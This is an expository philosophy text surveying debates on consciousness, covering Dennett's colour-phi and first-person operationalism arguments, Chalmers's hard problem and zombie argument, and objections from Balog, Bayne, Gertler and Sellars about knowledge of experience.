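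Dennett challenges the idea that there must still be a right answer even if nobody can find it. He cites experiments in which people wear spectacles that turn everything upside down and, after several days, adapt remarkably well. Has their visual field turned the right way up again, or have they got used to an upside-down one? He thinks only a naive view of vision would make us insist on an answer, since "the right way up" means nothing here apart from how people are disposed to react. He suspects that tastes are similar. Chase's wife tells him that adding dislike to an experience changes it, and he comes to think she may be right. But if a taste includes our reactions to it, it is not intrinsic.

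The comparison with the spectacles is the weak point of Dennett's argument. Seeing things the right way up is plausibly a matter of how vision fits with touch and movement, but it is much less plausible that whether something tastes salty or sweet is only a matter of how I react, and a realist will not accept that without a further argument. The taste of Chase's coffee six years ago could also be a fact that nobody can recover, like the number of Carnap's sneezes.

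The example also doesn't refute the claim that I am having some experience now. Chase, like Churchland's spy, may be wrong about which experience he is having, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong about having one. Dennett anticipates the reply "I know how it is with me right now", and asks what the point of saying so is if it doesn't help settle whether Chase or Sanborn is right. He sees the person who says it as like Wittgenstein's man with his hand on his head. But the reply does imply that any theory on which coffee doesn't taste of anything is false. The realist has to add that "taste" here means more than a set of reactions, and Dennett says that idea is too confused to rely on.

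### The spot that changes colour

Chase's two hypotheses concern a gap of six years. Dennett later argued that a similar problem arises within a fraction of a second, this time using a real experiment. If one light flashes and then another flashes close by, people often see a single light move from the first place to the second. Films and neon signs produce the appearance of movement in this way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman wondered what would happen if the lights had different colours. The psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this and reported the results in *Shape and Color in Apparent Motion* (1976).

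In Dennett's description of the experiment, a coloured spot appears for 150 milliseconds, the screen goes blank for 50, and then a spot of another colour appears a short distance away for 150. People report seeing one spot that moves across and changes colour abruptly about halfway. If the first spot is red and the second green, they seem to see the moving spot turn green before it reaches the second spot's position. But until the second spot appears, the brain has no information about whether anything will move, in which direction, or what the next colour will be.

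Unless people can see into the future, the brain must produce the change of colour after the green light appears. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne described two ways in which this could happen:

- On the "Orwellian" account, the subject first experiences a red spot and then a green one, with nothing in between. Her brain then replaces the memory with a false one of a moving spot, as the Ministry of Truth rewrites old newspapers in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
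- On the "Stalinesque" account, her brain holds back the experience until the green light has registered. It adds the intermediate movement, and only then does she experience anything. The name refers to Stalin's show trials, in which the false testimony was ready before the trial began.

The subject says the same thing on both accounts, because she sincerely remembers a spot that moved and changed colour, and would remember it whether or not she had experienced it. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that outside observers cannot tell which account is true either, because defenders of the two accounts could agree about everything that happens in her brain, including when and where it produces the false information. They disagree only about whether the brain produces this information before or after the experience.

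Timing her response would not settle which account is right. If we ask her to press a button as soon as she sees red, she will probably press it about as quickly when a green spot follows as when none does. This seems to count against the Stalinesque account, because she starts to respond before her brain could have finished editing. But its defender can say that she began to press the button unconsciously and had the experience afterwards. A defender of the Orwellian account can say that she saw the red spot, pressed the button and then forgot what she had seen. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no real difference between the two accounts. On their own theory, different parts of the brain settle different features of the scene at different times, and there is no single point that information has to reach to become conscious.

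Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), calls his position "first-person operationalism". An operationalist holds that a difference exists only if some procedure would reveal it. Dennett applies this to the subject's own experience, denying that anyone could be conscious of something without believing that she was conscious of it. If she never comes to believe that she saw a plain red spot followed by a plain green one, then she never had that experience and cannot have forgotten it.

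Dennett's claim differs from the infallibility that Descartes wanted. Descartes said that if I believe I seem to see a light, then I do seem to see one, whereas Dennett says that if I do *not* believe it, then I don't seem to see one. Dennett makes this claim only about consciousness, so he does not need the verifiability principle as a general rule about meaning. But he still needs a reason to believe the claim, and the fact that we cannot tell the two accounts apart is a reason only for someone who already doubts that there are undetectable differences in experience.

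Block, commenting on the paper in the journal that published it, accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of begging the question against phenomenal consciousness. A realist can say that the subject's inability to tell afterwards what she experienced does not settle what she experienced at the time. Suppose a patient screams during an operation, and a drug then erases her memory of it. We do not conclude that she felt nothing. Dennett would reply that there is plenty of other evidence in her case, including the scream, and that the distinction between experiencing something and remembering it makes sense over minutes. He doubts that it still makes sense over a fifth of a second. But if there is a fact about what the patient felt, something must explain why such facts disappear as the interval gets shorter. Perhaps they become vague, just as there may be no exact moment at which she falls asleep. That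 would support Dennett about the effect psychologists call colour phi, without implying that experience in general depends on what people later believe.

Many physicalists would also reject Dennett's conclusion. If an experience of red *is* a certain kind of brain activity, she had the experience when that activity occurred, whatever she remembers. Scientists could look for activity that accompanies experience in undisputed cases and then check when it occurs in this one. Dennett objects that they would first have to decide which activity counts as the experience, and that they couldn't use the undisputed cases to decide, because experience, memory and report all occur together in those cases.

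Later experiments have not settled the question. In a 2013 study by Claire Sergent and colleagues, a faint striped patch appeared briefly on one side of a screen, and a signal then drew people's attention to one side or the other. When the signal came on the same side as the patch, people reported the direction of the stripes more accurately and more often said that they had seen them, even when the signal came as much as 400 milliseconds after the patch had gone. The researchers concluded that attention can bring about a conscious perception of something after it has gone. This would support the Stalinesque account, because it suggests that conscious experience can be delayed. But someone who favours the Orwellian account can say that people briefly saw the patch every time and that the signal kept them from forgetting it.

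Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog reported a more surprising delay in *Feature Integration within Discrete Time Windows* (2019). They showed people a rapid stream of lines, one of which had a small sideways break, and people saw the break in the whole stream. If a later line broke in the opposite direction, the two breaks tended to cancel out, and people could not report either one separately. This could happen with lines up to 450 milliseconds apart. The researchers concluded that the brain unconsciously processes what happens within such a window and produces a single conscious percept at the end. Again, though, people might see each break as it appears and forget it almost at once.

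Any experiment that relies only on what people report afterwards would face the same problem, since both accounts predict the same reports. Experimenters can make one account more attractive by showing that the other needs a longer delay or faster forgetting than the brain seems capable of. Scientists often choose this way between theories that both fit the data. To go further, the experimenters would need evidence of experience that does not depend on the subject's later judgement, and according to first-person operationalism, no such evidence can exist. The view also implies that Cohen and Dennett's patient with the isolated colour areas has no experience of red, however normal the activity in those areas, because he does not believe that he sees red.

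## Chalmers's hard problem and his answer to the objection, 1994 to 1996

Dennett concluded that if even the subject cannot detect a difference in experience, there is no difference. Chalmers instead began by accepting that nobody can observe another person's experience, and asked what it would take to explain experience, in a 1994 talk in Tucson, Arizona, and a 1995 paper.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), a reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers wrote that he had mostly supplied "a catchy name" for a problem philosophers already knew about. In 1974 Thomas Nagel had argued that someone could know every physical fact about a bat without knowing what it is like to be one. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something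 red, she seems to learn what red looks like, and Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she gains only an ability, such as recognising red things. In 1983 Joseph Levine described an "explanatory gap" between physical processes and experience. He thought that an experience might be identical to a physical process, but that we still could not explain why that process feels the way it does.

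### What a mechanism explains

The functions in the example of the burnt hand come from Chalmers's list of easy problems, which also includes the difference between being awake and being asleep. He expected scientists to need a century or two to work out the details, but he was confident that they would succeed because of what the words on the list mean. The ability to report mental states, for example, is just a certain capacity, and showing how the brain retrieves the information and turns it into speech explains that capacity. Someone who accepted this explanation but still asked how the states are reportable would have misunderstood the word "reportable". Similarly, a gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so once biologists had shown how DNA does this, they did not also have to explain why DNA is a gene.

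Suppose scientists have explained how the brain tells a burn from a tickle, moves the hand and produces the words "that burns". Chalmers argues that someone could still ask why the burn hurts without having misunderstood anything, because "it hurts" does not mean "it makes me pull my hand away and complain". He allows that the hurting may also have a function, perhaps an important one, but describing that function would not explain why a feeling accompanies it. A functionalist will reject the question, so the argument depends on what we mean by "pain".

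Chalmers tests his distinction on two theories of the time. The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised unconscious processors and one "global workspace". A processor that gains access to the workspace can broadcast its message to all the others. When I burn my hand, for example, information about the burn reaches the workspace, and the systems for speech, memory and planning can all use it. Chalmers thinks this may explain how information becomes available for report, but not why we experience it. The only explanation the theory offers is that the information is widely available, which leaves open why wide availability should come with experience.

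Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that the basis of consciousness is a rhythm in the cerebral cortex, in which groups of neurons oscillate together 35 to 75 times a second. The brain processes an object's shape and colour separately, and the shared rhythm might mark them as belonging to the same object. Chalmers replies that this would explain how the brain combines information, but not why we experience the result. Koch himself had told an interviewer in 1992 that he was setting subjective feelings aside because they "may not have a scientific solution".

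Chalmers makes the same complaint about theories that appeal to chaos or quantum mechanics. He argues that every physical theory describes structures and how they change, and that we can derive only more facts about structure and change from such a description. Such facts can tell us something about experience. For example, the visual system analyses light along three dimensions, which helps explain why the colours we experience vary in three ways. But Chalmers thinks there is more to seeing red than red's place among those colours.

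If he is right, better tests would not solve the hard problem. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) imagines an impossible device, an "experience meter" that could show whether a system is conscious. We could use it to discover which physical processes accompany experience, and this would answer the objection that claims about experience are untestable. But we still would not know why those processes accompany it.

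### Experience and the vital spirit

Scientists have often stopped believing in things that once seemed necessary. Vitalists thought that living things must contain a vital spirit, because they doubted that physical mechanisms could make anything grow, reproduce or adapt. Once biochemists found the mechanisms, scientists no longer had any reason to believe in the spirit. Perhaps they will stop believing in experience for the same reason.

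Chalmers answers that people posited the vital spirit to explain what living things do, whereas nobody posited experience to explain anything. Experience is an explanandum, something we want a theory to explain. A better theory can show that we don't need something we had posited, but a theory of consciousness that denies experience doesn't explain what it set out to explain.

This needs support from the certainty argument, because people sometimes try to explain things that turn out not to exist, as astronomers did with the canals on Mars. So Chalmers needs a reason to think that we cannot be wrong about experience in the same way. He writes in his book that we are surer of experience than of anything else in the world, and that he has tried hard to convince himself that there is nothing there, without success. He admits that he cannot prove that experience exists, but he thinks it would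 be a mistake to ask for a proof, because we know about experience more directly than about anything else. What could justify such knowledge is a separate question.

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett imagines a vitalist who talks like Chalmers. The vitalist calls reproduction, growth and self-repair the easy problems of life, and life itself the hard problem. He claims he can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. Dennett says the vitalist cannot really imagine this, and that Chalmers has to show why his own question about experience is any better.

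Dennett also examines his own consciousness and reports, among other things, his delight in some things and dismay at others, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and the tears that come when he remembers the death of someone he loved. He counts all of these as functions or dispositions to perform them, and if he subtracts them, he finds nothing left to wonder about. He compares Chalmers to a "cutist", who proposes that physicists add cuteness to mass and charge as a fundamental property because some things are so obviously cute. Physicists had independent evidence for mass and charge, and Dennett asks what independent evidence there is for experience.

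Chalmers replied that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because real vitalists had asked a different question. They wanted to know how a merely physical system could do such complicated things, not why doing them came with life. He thought the other analogies failed too. The theory of molecular motion explains how heat spreads and why it makes metal expand, and leaves out only how heat feels. Once we explain what cute things look like and how we react to them, only our experience of them is left. As for independent evidence, he pointed out that all our evidence for space and time is about where and when things happen, and he saw nothing wrong with evidence for experience that is itself experience.

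Chalmers also answers Dennett's subtraction argument with an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing noticeable remains, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. So even if there could be no experience without functions, experience might still be more than functions.

Chalmers may be right about the history of vitalism, but that does not settle the matter, because Dennett's vitalist could be confused even if no such person ever lived. To show that his own question is different, Chalmers has to say that he is aware of something besides functions, and Dennett denies this. Chalmers concedes that all his arguments assume that experience exists and is distinct from any function. In his informal surveys, people who thought there was something further to explain outnumbered those who did not by two or three to one. This is a reason to ask Dennett for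 an argument, but it does not show that the majority is right, because most people could share an illusion.

### The zombie argument

If experience is something beyond function, it may also be something beyond the physical. My zombie twin touches the stove, pulls his hand away and says "that burns", but nothing hurts. Chalmers does not think there are any zombies. He expects that an exact physical copy of him would be conscious, given the actual laws of nature. He claims only that the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, and he argues from a whole world of them:

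1. People in our world have experiences.
2. It is logically possible for a world to match ours in every physical respect and yet contain no experience.
3. So a complete list of the physical facts about our world would leave something out, namely the facts about experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

Let P be all the physical facts about our world, and let Q be "someone is in pain". If Q is true, physicalism requires that P necessarily guarantee Q. Line 2 contradicts this because it implies that P could be true without Q. But if Q is false, physicalists don't have to show that anything guarantees it. So the argument needs line 1 as well as the possibility of zombies.

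The evidence for line 1 has to be first-personal, because everyone in the zombie world behaves as we do, so nothing we can observe about other people shows that we are not in it. Katalin Balog raised a related objection in 1999. She argued that a zombie could give the same argument with true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument must be invalid. Chalmers replied that the zombie's first premise is false. If a zombie Chalmers says that there are experiences and a zombie Dennett says that there are not, the zombie Dennett is right. This is a good defence of the argument's logic, but it shows how much the argument depends on line 1. The zombie asserts that line just as sincerely, and has the same public evidence as we do. If we are entitled to line 1 and the zombie is not, the difference must come from our experience itself.

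For line 2, Chalmers puts the burden of proof on his opponents. Nobody has built a mile-high unicycle, he argues, but the idea makes sense, and anyone who calls it contradictory should show the contradiction. He also uses Ned Block's example in which the people of China each act as one neuron, communicating by radio to control a robot body. Chalmers thinks this system would probably be conscious, but that we can coherently suppose it is not. If so, the meaning of "experience" does not guarantee that a system organised like a brain has experiences. He does not see how replacing the people with real neurons could provide that guarantee.

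Some physicalists, including Dennett, reply that nobody can coherently conceive of a zombie. They think when I picture something that does everything I do, I am picturing a conscious person and calling him unconscious. Chalmers agrees that people can misdescribe what they imagine. Someone might think she can conceive of Fermat's last theorem being false because she can picture famous mathematicians announcing a counterexample, but she has only pictured them making a mistake. He says a critic has to show that people who imagine zombies are misdescribing what they imagine in a similar way. The obvious way is to analyse pain as a function, but he thinks this changes the subject.

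The example of Fermat's theorem is a problem for Chalmers, however. For more than three centuries nobody could prove that a counterexample was impossible, though it was. Failing to notice a contradiction is therefore weak evidence that there is none, especially in a description as complicated as that of a whole brain. Chalmers answers that the extra detail could matter only by giving the brain more sophisticated functions, and that we can imagine these as sophisticated as we like without imagining any experience. This will persuade only someone who already thinks that no amount of function is enough for experience.

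Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Before chemists analysed water, people could coherently suppose that it was not H₂O, but water is H₂O, and Saul Kripke argued that it could not have been anything else. Pain might be a brain process in the same way. Tom Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, two of the commentators on the 1995 paper, took this view. If scientists find that a brain process and an experience always occur together, the best explanation may be that they are the same thing.

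Chalmers replies that someone who imagines that water is not H₂O is imagining something possible but describing it wrongly. She pictures a world in which some other liquid fills the rivers and quenches thirst. That liquid would not be water, because we use "water" for whatever actually fills our rivers. In his terms, "water" has two "intensions", or rules for what it picks out in a possible world. Its primary intension picks out the watery stuff in a world considered as the actual one. Its secondary intension picks out H₂O in every world, because that is what the watery stuff turned out to be in ours.

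Suppose "pain" turns out to refer to a brain process. A zombie would have that process, so I may be wrong to say that it has no pain. But I am still imagining a world in which the process occurs and nothing hurts. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that anything hurts, whatever "pain" refers to.

A physicalist can insist that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness is impossible, even though nothing in our concepts rules it out. Chalmers objects that this requires a kind of necessity we have no reason to believe in. He argues that someone who knew the physical facts about DNA and understood the word "gene" could work out that DNA carries genes, but nobody could similarly work out that a brain process hurts. The identity of pain with a brain process would therefore have to be a brute fact, like a fundamental law of nature. Physicalists such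 as David Papineau answer that identities don't need explaining, and that it makes no sense to ask why Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain. Chalmers says we could at least derive that identity from the physical facts about the man and the use of his names.

Both sides of this dispute accept that experience exists, but they disagree about necessity. A physicalist who takes the second line can accept the whole certainty argument. She also has to accept the explanatory gap, and Chalmers says that her theory of consciousness would look like his own for most purposes.

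### What Chalmers grants to the verifiability objection

Chalmers proposes that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, and that basic laws connect it with physical processes. He compares this to the nineteenth century, when James Clerk Maxwell and others added charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic features of physics after attempts to explain electromagnetism mechanically had failed. Physicists could test Maxwell's laws by observing how things move, but Chalmers's laws could not be tested this way because they would leave every movement exactly as physics predicts.

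Apart from the point about the explanandum, Chalmers offers no argument in the 1995 paper against the rule that only what others can check is real. He goes into much more detail in the third chapter of *The Conscious Mind*, where he also concedes a great deal. Our grounds for believing in experience, he writes, "derive solely from our own experience of it". Someone who knew every physical fact about the universe but had no experience would never think of experience. She would find creatures that talked about their mysterious inner lives, and Chalmers says she would most naturally conclude that there was only the talk. He thinks it is unreasonable for *us* to deny experience, but only because we are acquainted with our own.

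Chalmers uses this as a further argument against explaining experience physically. There is a philosophical problem of other minds, but no problem of "other lives" or "other economies". Anyone who knew enough physical facts could tell whether something was alive, and could also tell whether it had experiences if the physical facts settled that.

Chalmers therefore accepts the first line of the verifiability objection, that nobody else can check whether I have experiences. He also agrees with his critics that someone relying on public evidence alone should probably conclude that nobody has experiences. Simplicity justified belief in the distant photon, but it can't justify belief in experience, because he admits that a theory that denies experience is simpler. He disagrees with his critics about whether a person may also count what only she can confirm.

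Even those who do count their own experience face a difficulty, since each of them can observe only one case. Chalmers concedes that theories of consciousness will always be partly speculative, because there can be no conclusive experimental tests between observers. In the book he adds that the science of consciousness will probably never have the empirical credentials of other sciences. He offers other ways to judge a theory:

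- It should fit what each of us knows about our own experience.
- It should assume that people's reports and memories of their experiences are mostly accurate, unless there is reason to think otherwise.
- Its laws should be the same at all times and places, and should not depend on arbitrary details, such as how the molecules happen to lie within a neuron.
- It should be simple, and should cohere with the rest of science.
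- It should fit common sense reasonably well.

These criteria exclude some theories that nobody could refute by observation. In 1995, Chalmers considered the theory that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. I seem to remember being conscious in 1994, but I would have that memory even if the theory were true. We can still reject this theory, and the theory that only I am conscious, because both make an exception for no reason and simpler laws fit the same evidence.

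Relying on reports is harder to justify. Chalmers says that if they were entirely unreliable, the world would be an unreasonable place and no theory of consciousness would be possible. That explains why researchers have to rely on reports, but it isn't evidence that the reports are reliable. His other reason is that his own reports are mostly accurate, which is again Mill's inference from one case.

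The criteria are less certain when applied to systems that differ from us. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation must have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. To show this, he supposes the opposite, for example that a silicon copy of my brain would experience blue where I experience red. If my neurons were replaced a few at a time, some small replacement would have to make a noticeable difference to my experience. If that silicon circuit were then installed next to the neurons it copies, with a switch between them, flipping the switch would change my experience from red to blue and back. But I could never notice the change, because my brain would keep working in exactly the same way. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept, since people who are paying attention normally notice large changes in their experience.

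Chalmers is close to Dennett here, because both refuse to believe in changes that the subject could not notice. But Dennett would say that no change had taken place, while Chalmers says that such a change is logically possible but no more plausible than the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. A critic who thinks that experience depends on biology can answer that all our evidence about noticing comes from people with ordinary brains and may not apply to someone with a silicon circuit and a switch.

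The patient with the isolated colour areas is also a difficult case. He sincerely denies seeing any colour. Under Chalmers's criteria, we should trust sincere reports but expect exceptions, and his examples include brain-damaged patients who are blind and deny it. Chalmers adds that people can usually notice their experiences, which makes a hidden experience of red unlikely but does not rule it out.

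Sometimes the criteria conflict. Chalmers speculates that experience might accompany all information processing, so that even a thermostat has some extremely simple experience. A law covering all information processing is simpler than one covering only certain kinds, but it conflicts with the common-sense view that thermostats feel nothing. A thermostat cannot report whether it has experience, and both laws could make the same predictions about every human being. In the book, Chalmers says that untestability would be a serious problem only if two equally simple theories fitted the data and met the other criteria, and that this may never happen. But it can also be hard to choose between a simpler theory and one that fits common sense better, and he gives no rule for weighing the two criteria.

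## How anyone could know of experience with certainty, 1996 to 2012

Chalmers's way of judging theories of consciousness starts from what each person knows about their own experience. In the fifth chapter of *The Conscious Mind*, he raised a difficulty about that knowledge, which he called "the greatest tension" facing a view like his. He imagined a zombie twin who has no consciousness but is also writing a book about it. The twin professes a love of deep greens and purples, argues with zombie materialists, pities his own imaginary zombie twin, and is utterly confident that he is conscious. Physical processes in the twin's brain explain every word he writes, and the same processes occur in Chalmers. The difficulty is to explain why Chalmers's belief that he is conscious is any better than the twin's.

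### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about one's own experience. Chalmers gets a paradox about such judgements from four claims, all of which he thinks are probably true:

1. Physical events have complete physical explanations.
2. The physical facts settle which judgements people make about experience. ("Judgement" here means only the functional side of a belief, such as a readiness to say certain things and draw certain inferences.)
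3. The physical facts do not logically guarantee that there is any experience.
4. We know that we have experiences.

The first two claims imply that there is a physical explanation of why I judge that my hand hurts. The third implies that this explanation would be just as good if nothing hurt. This fits badly with the fourth claim, because when people know a fact, that fact usually helps explain why they believe it. For example, the existence of stars helps explain why people believe in them. But we can probably explain why people believe in flying saucers without supposing that any exist, which is a reason to distrust that belief.

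Chalmers suggests how the explanation might go. Suppose engineers build a machine that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives, and someone asks it how it knows there is a red tricycle in front of it. The machine would naturally answer that it sees the tricycle. It would be badly designed if it could say only that the information had turned up in its database. Chalmers thinks a machine with this kind of access to its own perceptions might well go on to make claims about consciousness.

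Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accepting Chalmers's view amounts to believing in a miracle. On that view, he said, one thing makes me say that I am conscious, another makes the statement true, and a separate law of nature ensures that the two occur together. My brain would have produced the same words without that law. So experience plays no part in how my brain concludes that I am conscious, and the conclusion just happens to be correct.

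Chalmers can answer that a law makes people's experiences regularly match what they say about them, so that I am not merely lucky each time I say that something hurts. But then the law itself is a coincidence, because nothing in his view explains why the laws should give experience to the same creatures whose brains would have led them to claim it even if they had none.

A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain process seems better off, because she can say that the pain causes me to complain. Chalmers replies that if she finds zombies conceivable, she faces nearly the same paradox, since her explanation of my complaint does not imply that anything hurts. That seems too harsh, because if she is right that pain is a brain process, her explanation does refer to the pain, though under another name.

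### Having the experience as evidence

Two familiar theories of knowledge threaten Chalmers's position. On a causal theory, I can know about something only if it helps to cause my belief about it. On a reliabilist theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Chalmers could have accepted the second, because he thinks our judgements about experience are reliable in the actual world and a zombie's are not. He rejects both theories because neither allows for certainty.

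Chalmers's reason is that a causal or reliable link can always fail. If I were a brain in a vat, everything could seem the same even though there was no chair, so I cannot be certain about the chair. If I knew about my experiences only through such a link, I could not be certain about them either. He holds that I am certain about them, so I must know about them in some other way.

He proposes that the experience itself justifies the belief. Anyone who has a burning feeling already stands in a close relation to it, which he calls acquaintance, as Russell did. Acquaintance gives people evidence, but it is not knowledge, since they form no beliefs about many of their experiences. My twin's brain is just like mine, but he has no burning feeling and so lacks my evidence.

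Someone may object that I would have believed I had the feeling even without having it. Chalmers answers, "So what?" Evidence can support a belief that a person would have held without it. For example, a man who sees that it is raining has good evidence that it is, even if he is so pessimistic that he would have believed it with the curtains drawn.

Chalmers also points out that philosophers' sceptical scenarios nearly always leave the victim's experiences unchanged. Hardly anyone worries that he may really be having an experience of flashing yellow and green lights and a deafening noise.

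But "everything could seem the same" is ambiguous in the same way as Descartes's "I seem to see a light". If seeming is only a tendency to judge, then everything seems to the zombie exactly as it seems to me. Chalmers needs seeming to be a kind of experience, and an opponent who doubts that there is experience in the realist's sense will not grant that her evidence includes any. Chalmers accepts that she can deny the certainty he relies on, but says she should then conclude that we are all zombies, since that is the simpler view. Acquaintance is therefore an account of how people with experiences could be certain of them, but it cannot persuade someone who doubts that there are any.

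### A belief with the experience inside it

By 2003 Chalmers thought that his earlier treatment of the problem was "at best suboptimal". In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, he argues that some beliefs about experience contain the experience they are about. He begins with the different ways in which Jackson's Mary, just out of her black-and-white room and looking at a tomato, can think about the quality of her experience:

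- as the quality that red things typically cause in people, or in her;
- as "this quality", whatever it is that she is attending to;
- as the quality she now knows from having it.

Mary could think about it in the first way before she left the room. The second is like pointing at something without saying what it is. Only the third captures what she has learned. Chalmers then imagines a twin of Mary who has the same brain but has what we call green experiences when she sees tomatoes. The twin would learn something different on leaving her room, so what Mary learns must depend on her experience as well as her brain. A functionalist will reject the example, but Chalmers says at the outset that he assumes phenomenal realism.

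He calls a concept "direct" if a person forms it by attending to a quality while experiencing it. He pictures the concept as having a slot, which the quality itself fills. The quality is part of what gives the concept its content, not an outside cause of that content, as a tomato might be. The concept lasts only about as long as the experience.

Let E be the thought "this quality", and let R be the direct concept that I form in the same act of attention. A direct phenomenal belief says that E is R, or more loosely, "I am having *this*". Chalmers argues that such a belief cannot be false. For the burnt hand, the argument goes as follows:

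1. I attend to the burning feeling. E refers to the quality I am attending to. Call that quality q.
2. The same act of attention puts q into the slot in R, so R also refers to q.
3. E and R therefore refer to the same quality, and the belief that E is R is true.
4. If I had been attending to a different feeling, its quality would have filled the slot, and E would have referred to that quality too. I would have had a different belief, which would also have been true.
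5. If I had felt nothing, the slot would have been empty, and I would not have had a direct phenomenal belief at all.

This follows almost entirely from the definition of a direct belief, as Chalmers says. The substantial claim is that people sometimes have such beliefs.

Mary's belief about her experience may look as empty as "this is this". Schlick's "here now pain", which also lasted only as long as the act of pointing, faced a similar complaint. Chalmers replies that "this is this" gives us almost no information about the world, whereas Mary's belief rules out every situation in which she is having some other experience.

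He also answers Wittgenstein's diary example. He thinks a concept only has to be true of some things and false of others while it lasts, even if its owner could not recognise how to apply it again tomorrow. Mary could use R to judge that her sister is having the same experience at that moment, and she could be wrong. This answer assumes, against Wittgenstein, that some experiences simply are alike.

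If Chalmers is right, his zombie twin does not share his beliefs about experience. The zombie has no experience to fill the slot in its concept, and Chalmers thinks the concept is probably empty. Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia assumed that felt pain and its imitation produce the same beliefs, and Chalmers rejects that assumption. He can also reply to Yudkowsky that when an experience is already part of a belief, no law is needed to match the two. But a law is still needed to match the experience to what he says and writes, since his zombie twin says and writes the same things. Chalmers considered this kind of answer in 1996 and admitted it was still puzzling that consciousness should be irrelevant to the sounds we make when we talk about it.

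### What the belief leaves open

Few of our beliefs about experience are direct. When I think "I am in pain" or "this is a red experience", I usually apply a concept I already had, and I can misapply it. Chalmers uses this to explain the case of a person who expects a burn and mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one. Any direct belief she forms is about the coldness and is true. Her mistake is to classify the sensation as hot. Churchland's spy may have made the same kind of mistake, and so may some of the people who misreport their experiences in experiments.

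Beliefs that compare experiences can also be false, even if both concepts are direct. For example, someone might attend to a colour on the left of her visual field and another on the right, and wrongly judge that they match. The belief that one is *not* having a certain experience can be false too. Moving from an experience to a claim about "I" takes a further step. Chalmers suggests that Descartes's argument should have three stages, from "this is R" to "I have this" to "I exist", and says he has nothing special to add about Lichtenberg's objection to the second stage.

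A person can also be wrong about whether a belief is direct. Chalmers gives the example of Nancy, who looks at a square and tries to attend to its exact shade of red. She has not noticed that the left side is a slightly different shade from the right, so there is no single shade for her to attend to. She forms no direct belief, though she might well think she had if she knew some philosophy.

This matters because an infallible belief whose holder cannot tell that it is infallible may be no better than a lucky guess that 17 times 23 is 391. Chalmers suggests that cases like Nancy's are rare and that successful direct beliefs may be recognisable as a group, but he does not claim to have settled this. The zombie is a more worrying case, because a zombie that read his paper would also claim to have direct beliefs, and would always be wrong.

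Having a direct belief about an experience also doesn't show whether the experience is physical. In *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog (2012) defends a physicalist version of the same idea and explains it by comparing it to quotation. When we write "tree" in quotation marks to talk about the word, the expression contains the word it refers to. Balog suggests that the mind can similarly refer to an experience by using it as part of a thought. She agrees that some judgements of this kind cannot be false. But if pain is a brain state, a thought that contains a pain contains a brain state, and the account works just as well.

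Balog distinguishes having a state from analysing it into its components. Having a pain gives me real insight into what it is like, but it need not tell me what a neuroscientist would find. She thinks the same fact explains why zombies are conceivable even if they are impossible. My direct concept of pain refers to the pain by containing it, and includes no description from which I could work out that it is a brain state. If this is correct, I can be certain that I am having *this* without having any reason to think it is not physical.

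### Bayne on certainty

Bayne (2001), in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, argued that acquaintance cannot provide certainty any more than a reliable link can. As Chalmers reports the objection, it runs:

1. Acquaintance is not enough for certainty. I am acquainted with a feeling even when I am too distracted to judge it properly, so certainty also requires attention and other favourable conditions.
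2. I cannot be certain that those conditions hold.
3. So there are sceptical scenarios that I cannot rule out, and my belief about the feeling is not certain.

Chalmers replies that these scenarios are of the wrong kind. If the link between me and the chair fails, there may be no chair, and my belief may be false. If I am distracted, my belief may not be certain, but it doesn't follow that the feeling is absent. At most, then, Bayne has shown that I cannot be certain *that I am certain*. To conclude that I am not certain of the feeling, he would have to assume that being certain of something requires being certain of whatever makes that certainty possible. Chalmers rejects this assumption, just as many philosophers deny that knowing a belief is true requires knowing that it is justified.

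This answers the objection as it stands, but it leaves a kind of certainty that is not much use in an argument. If someone asks whether I am really certain or only confused, I may have no way to be sure. The experience is also absent in one scenario, the zombie's. Chalmers says acquaintance lets me rule that scenario out, because I have evidence that the zombie lacks. But the zombie would say so too, and it could also cite anything I cited in reply.

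Gertler makes a weaker claim about acquaintance, so she has less to defend. She holds that some introspective judgements are tied directly, and not merely causally, to the experiences that make them true, and that only the person's conscious states at the time justify them. She says that at least some of these judgements are better justified than any empirical judgement formed in another way, but she does not say that they are absolutely certain. A defender of the certainty argument who follows her can conclude only that a theory denying experience is probably false.

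### Sellars on the given

An older objection is that an experience is not the sort of thing that could justify a belief at all. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the "Myth of the Given" in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He argued that the classical theories of sense-data were committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

- **A.** If someone senses a red sense-datum, she thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
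- **B.** Nobody has to learn how to sense things.
- **C.** People do have to learn how to know that something is of a certain kind.

A newborn baby can presumably feel heat. A implies that the baby would know it is feeling heat, but C implies that it couldn't know this until it had learned to classify things.

Chalmers rejects A because he thinks we form no beliefs about most of our experiences. Sellars had considered rejecting A, and said that having an experience would then be "a noncognitive fact", which might be necessary for knowledge but could not itself be knowledge. Chalmers agrees, and claims only that an experience can justify a belief. He notes that Sellars never discusses this possibility.

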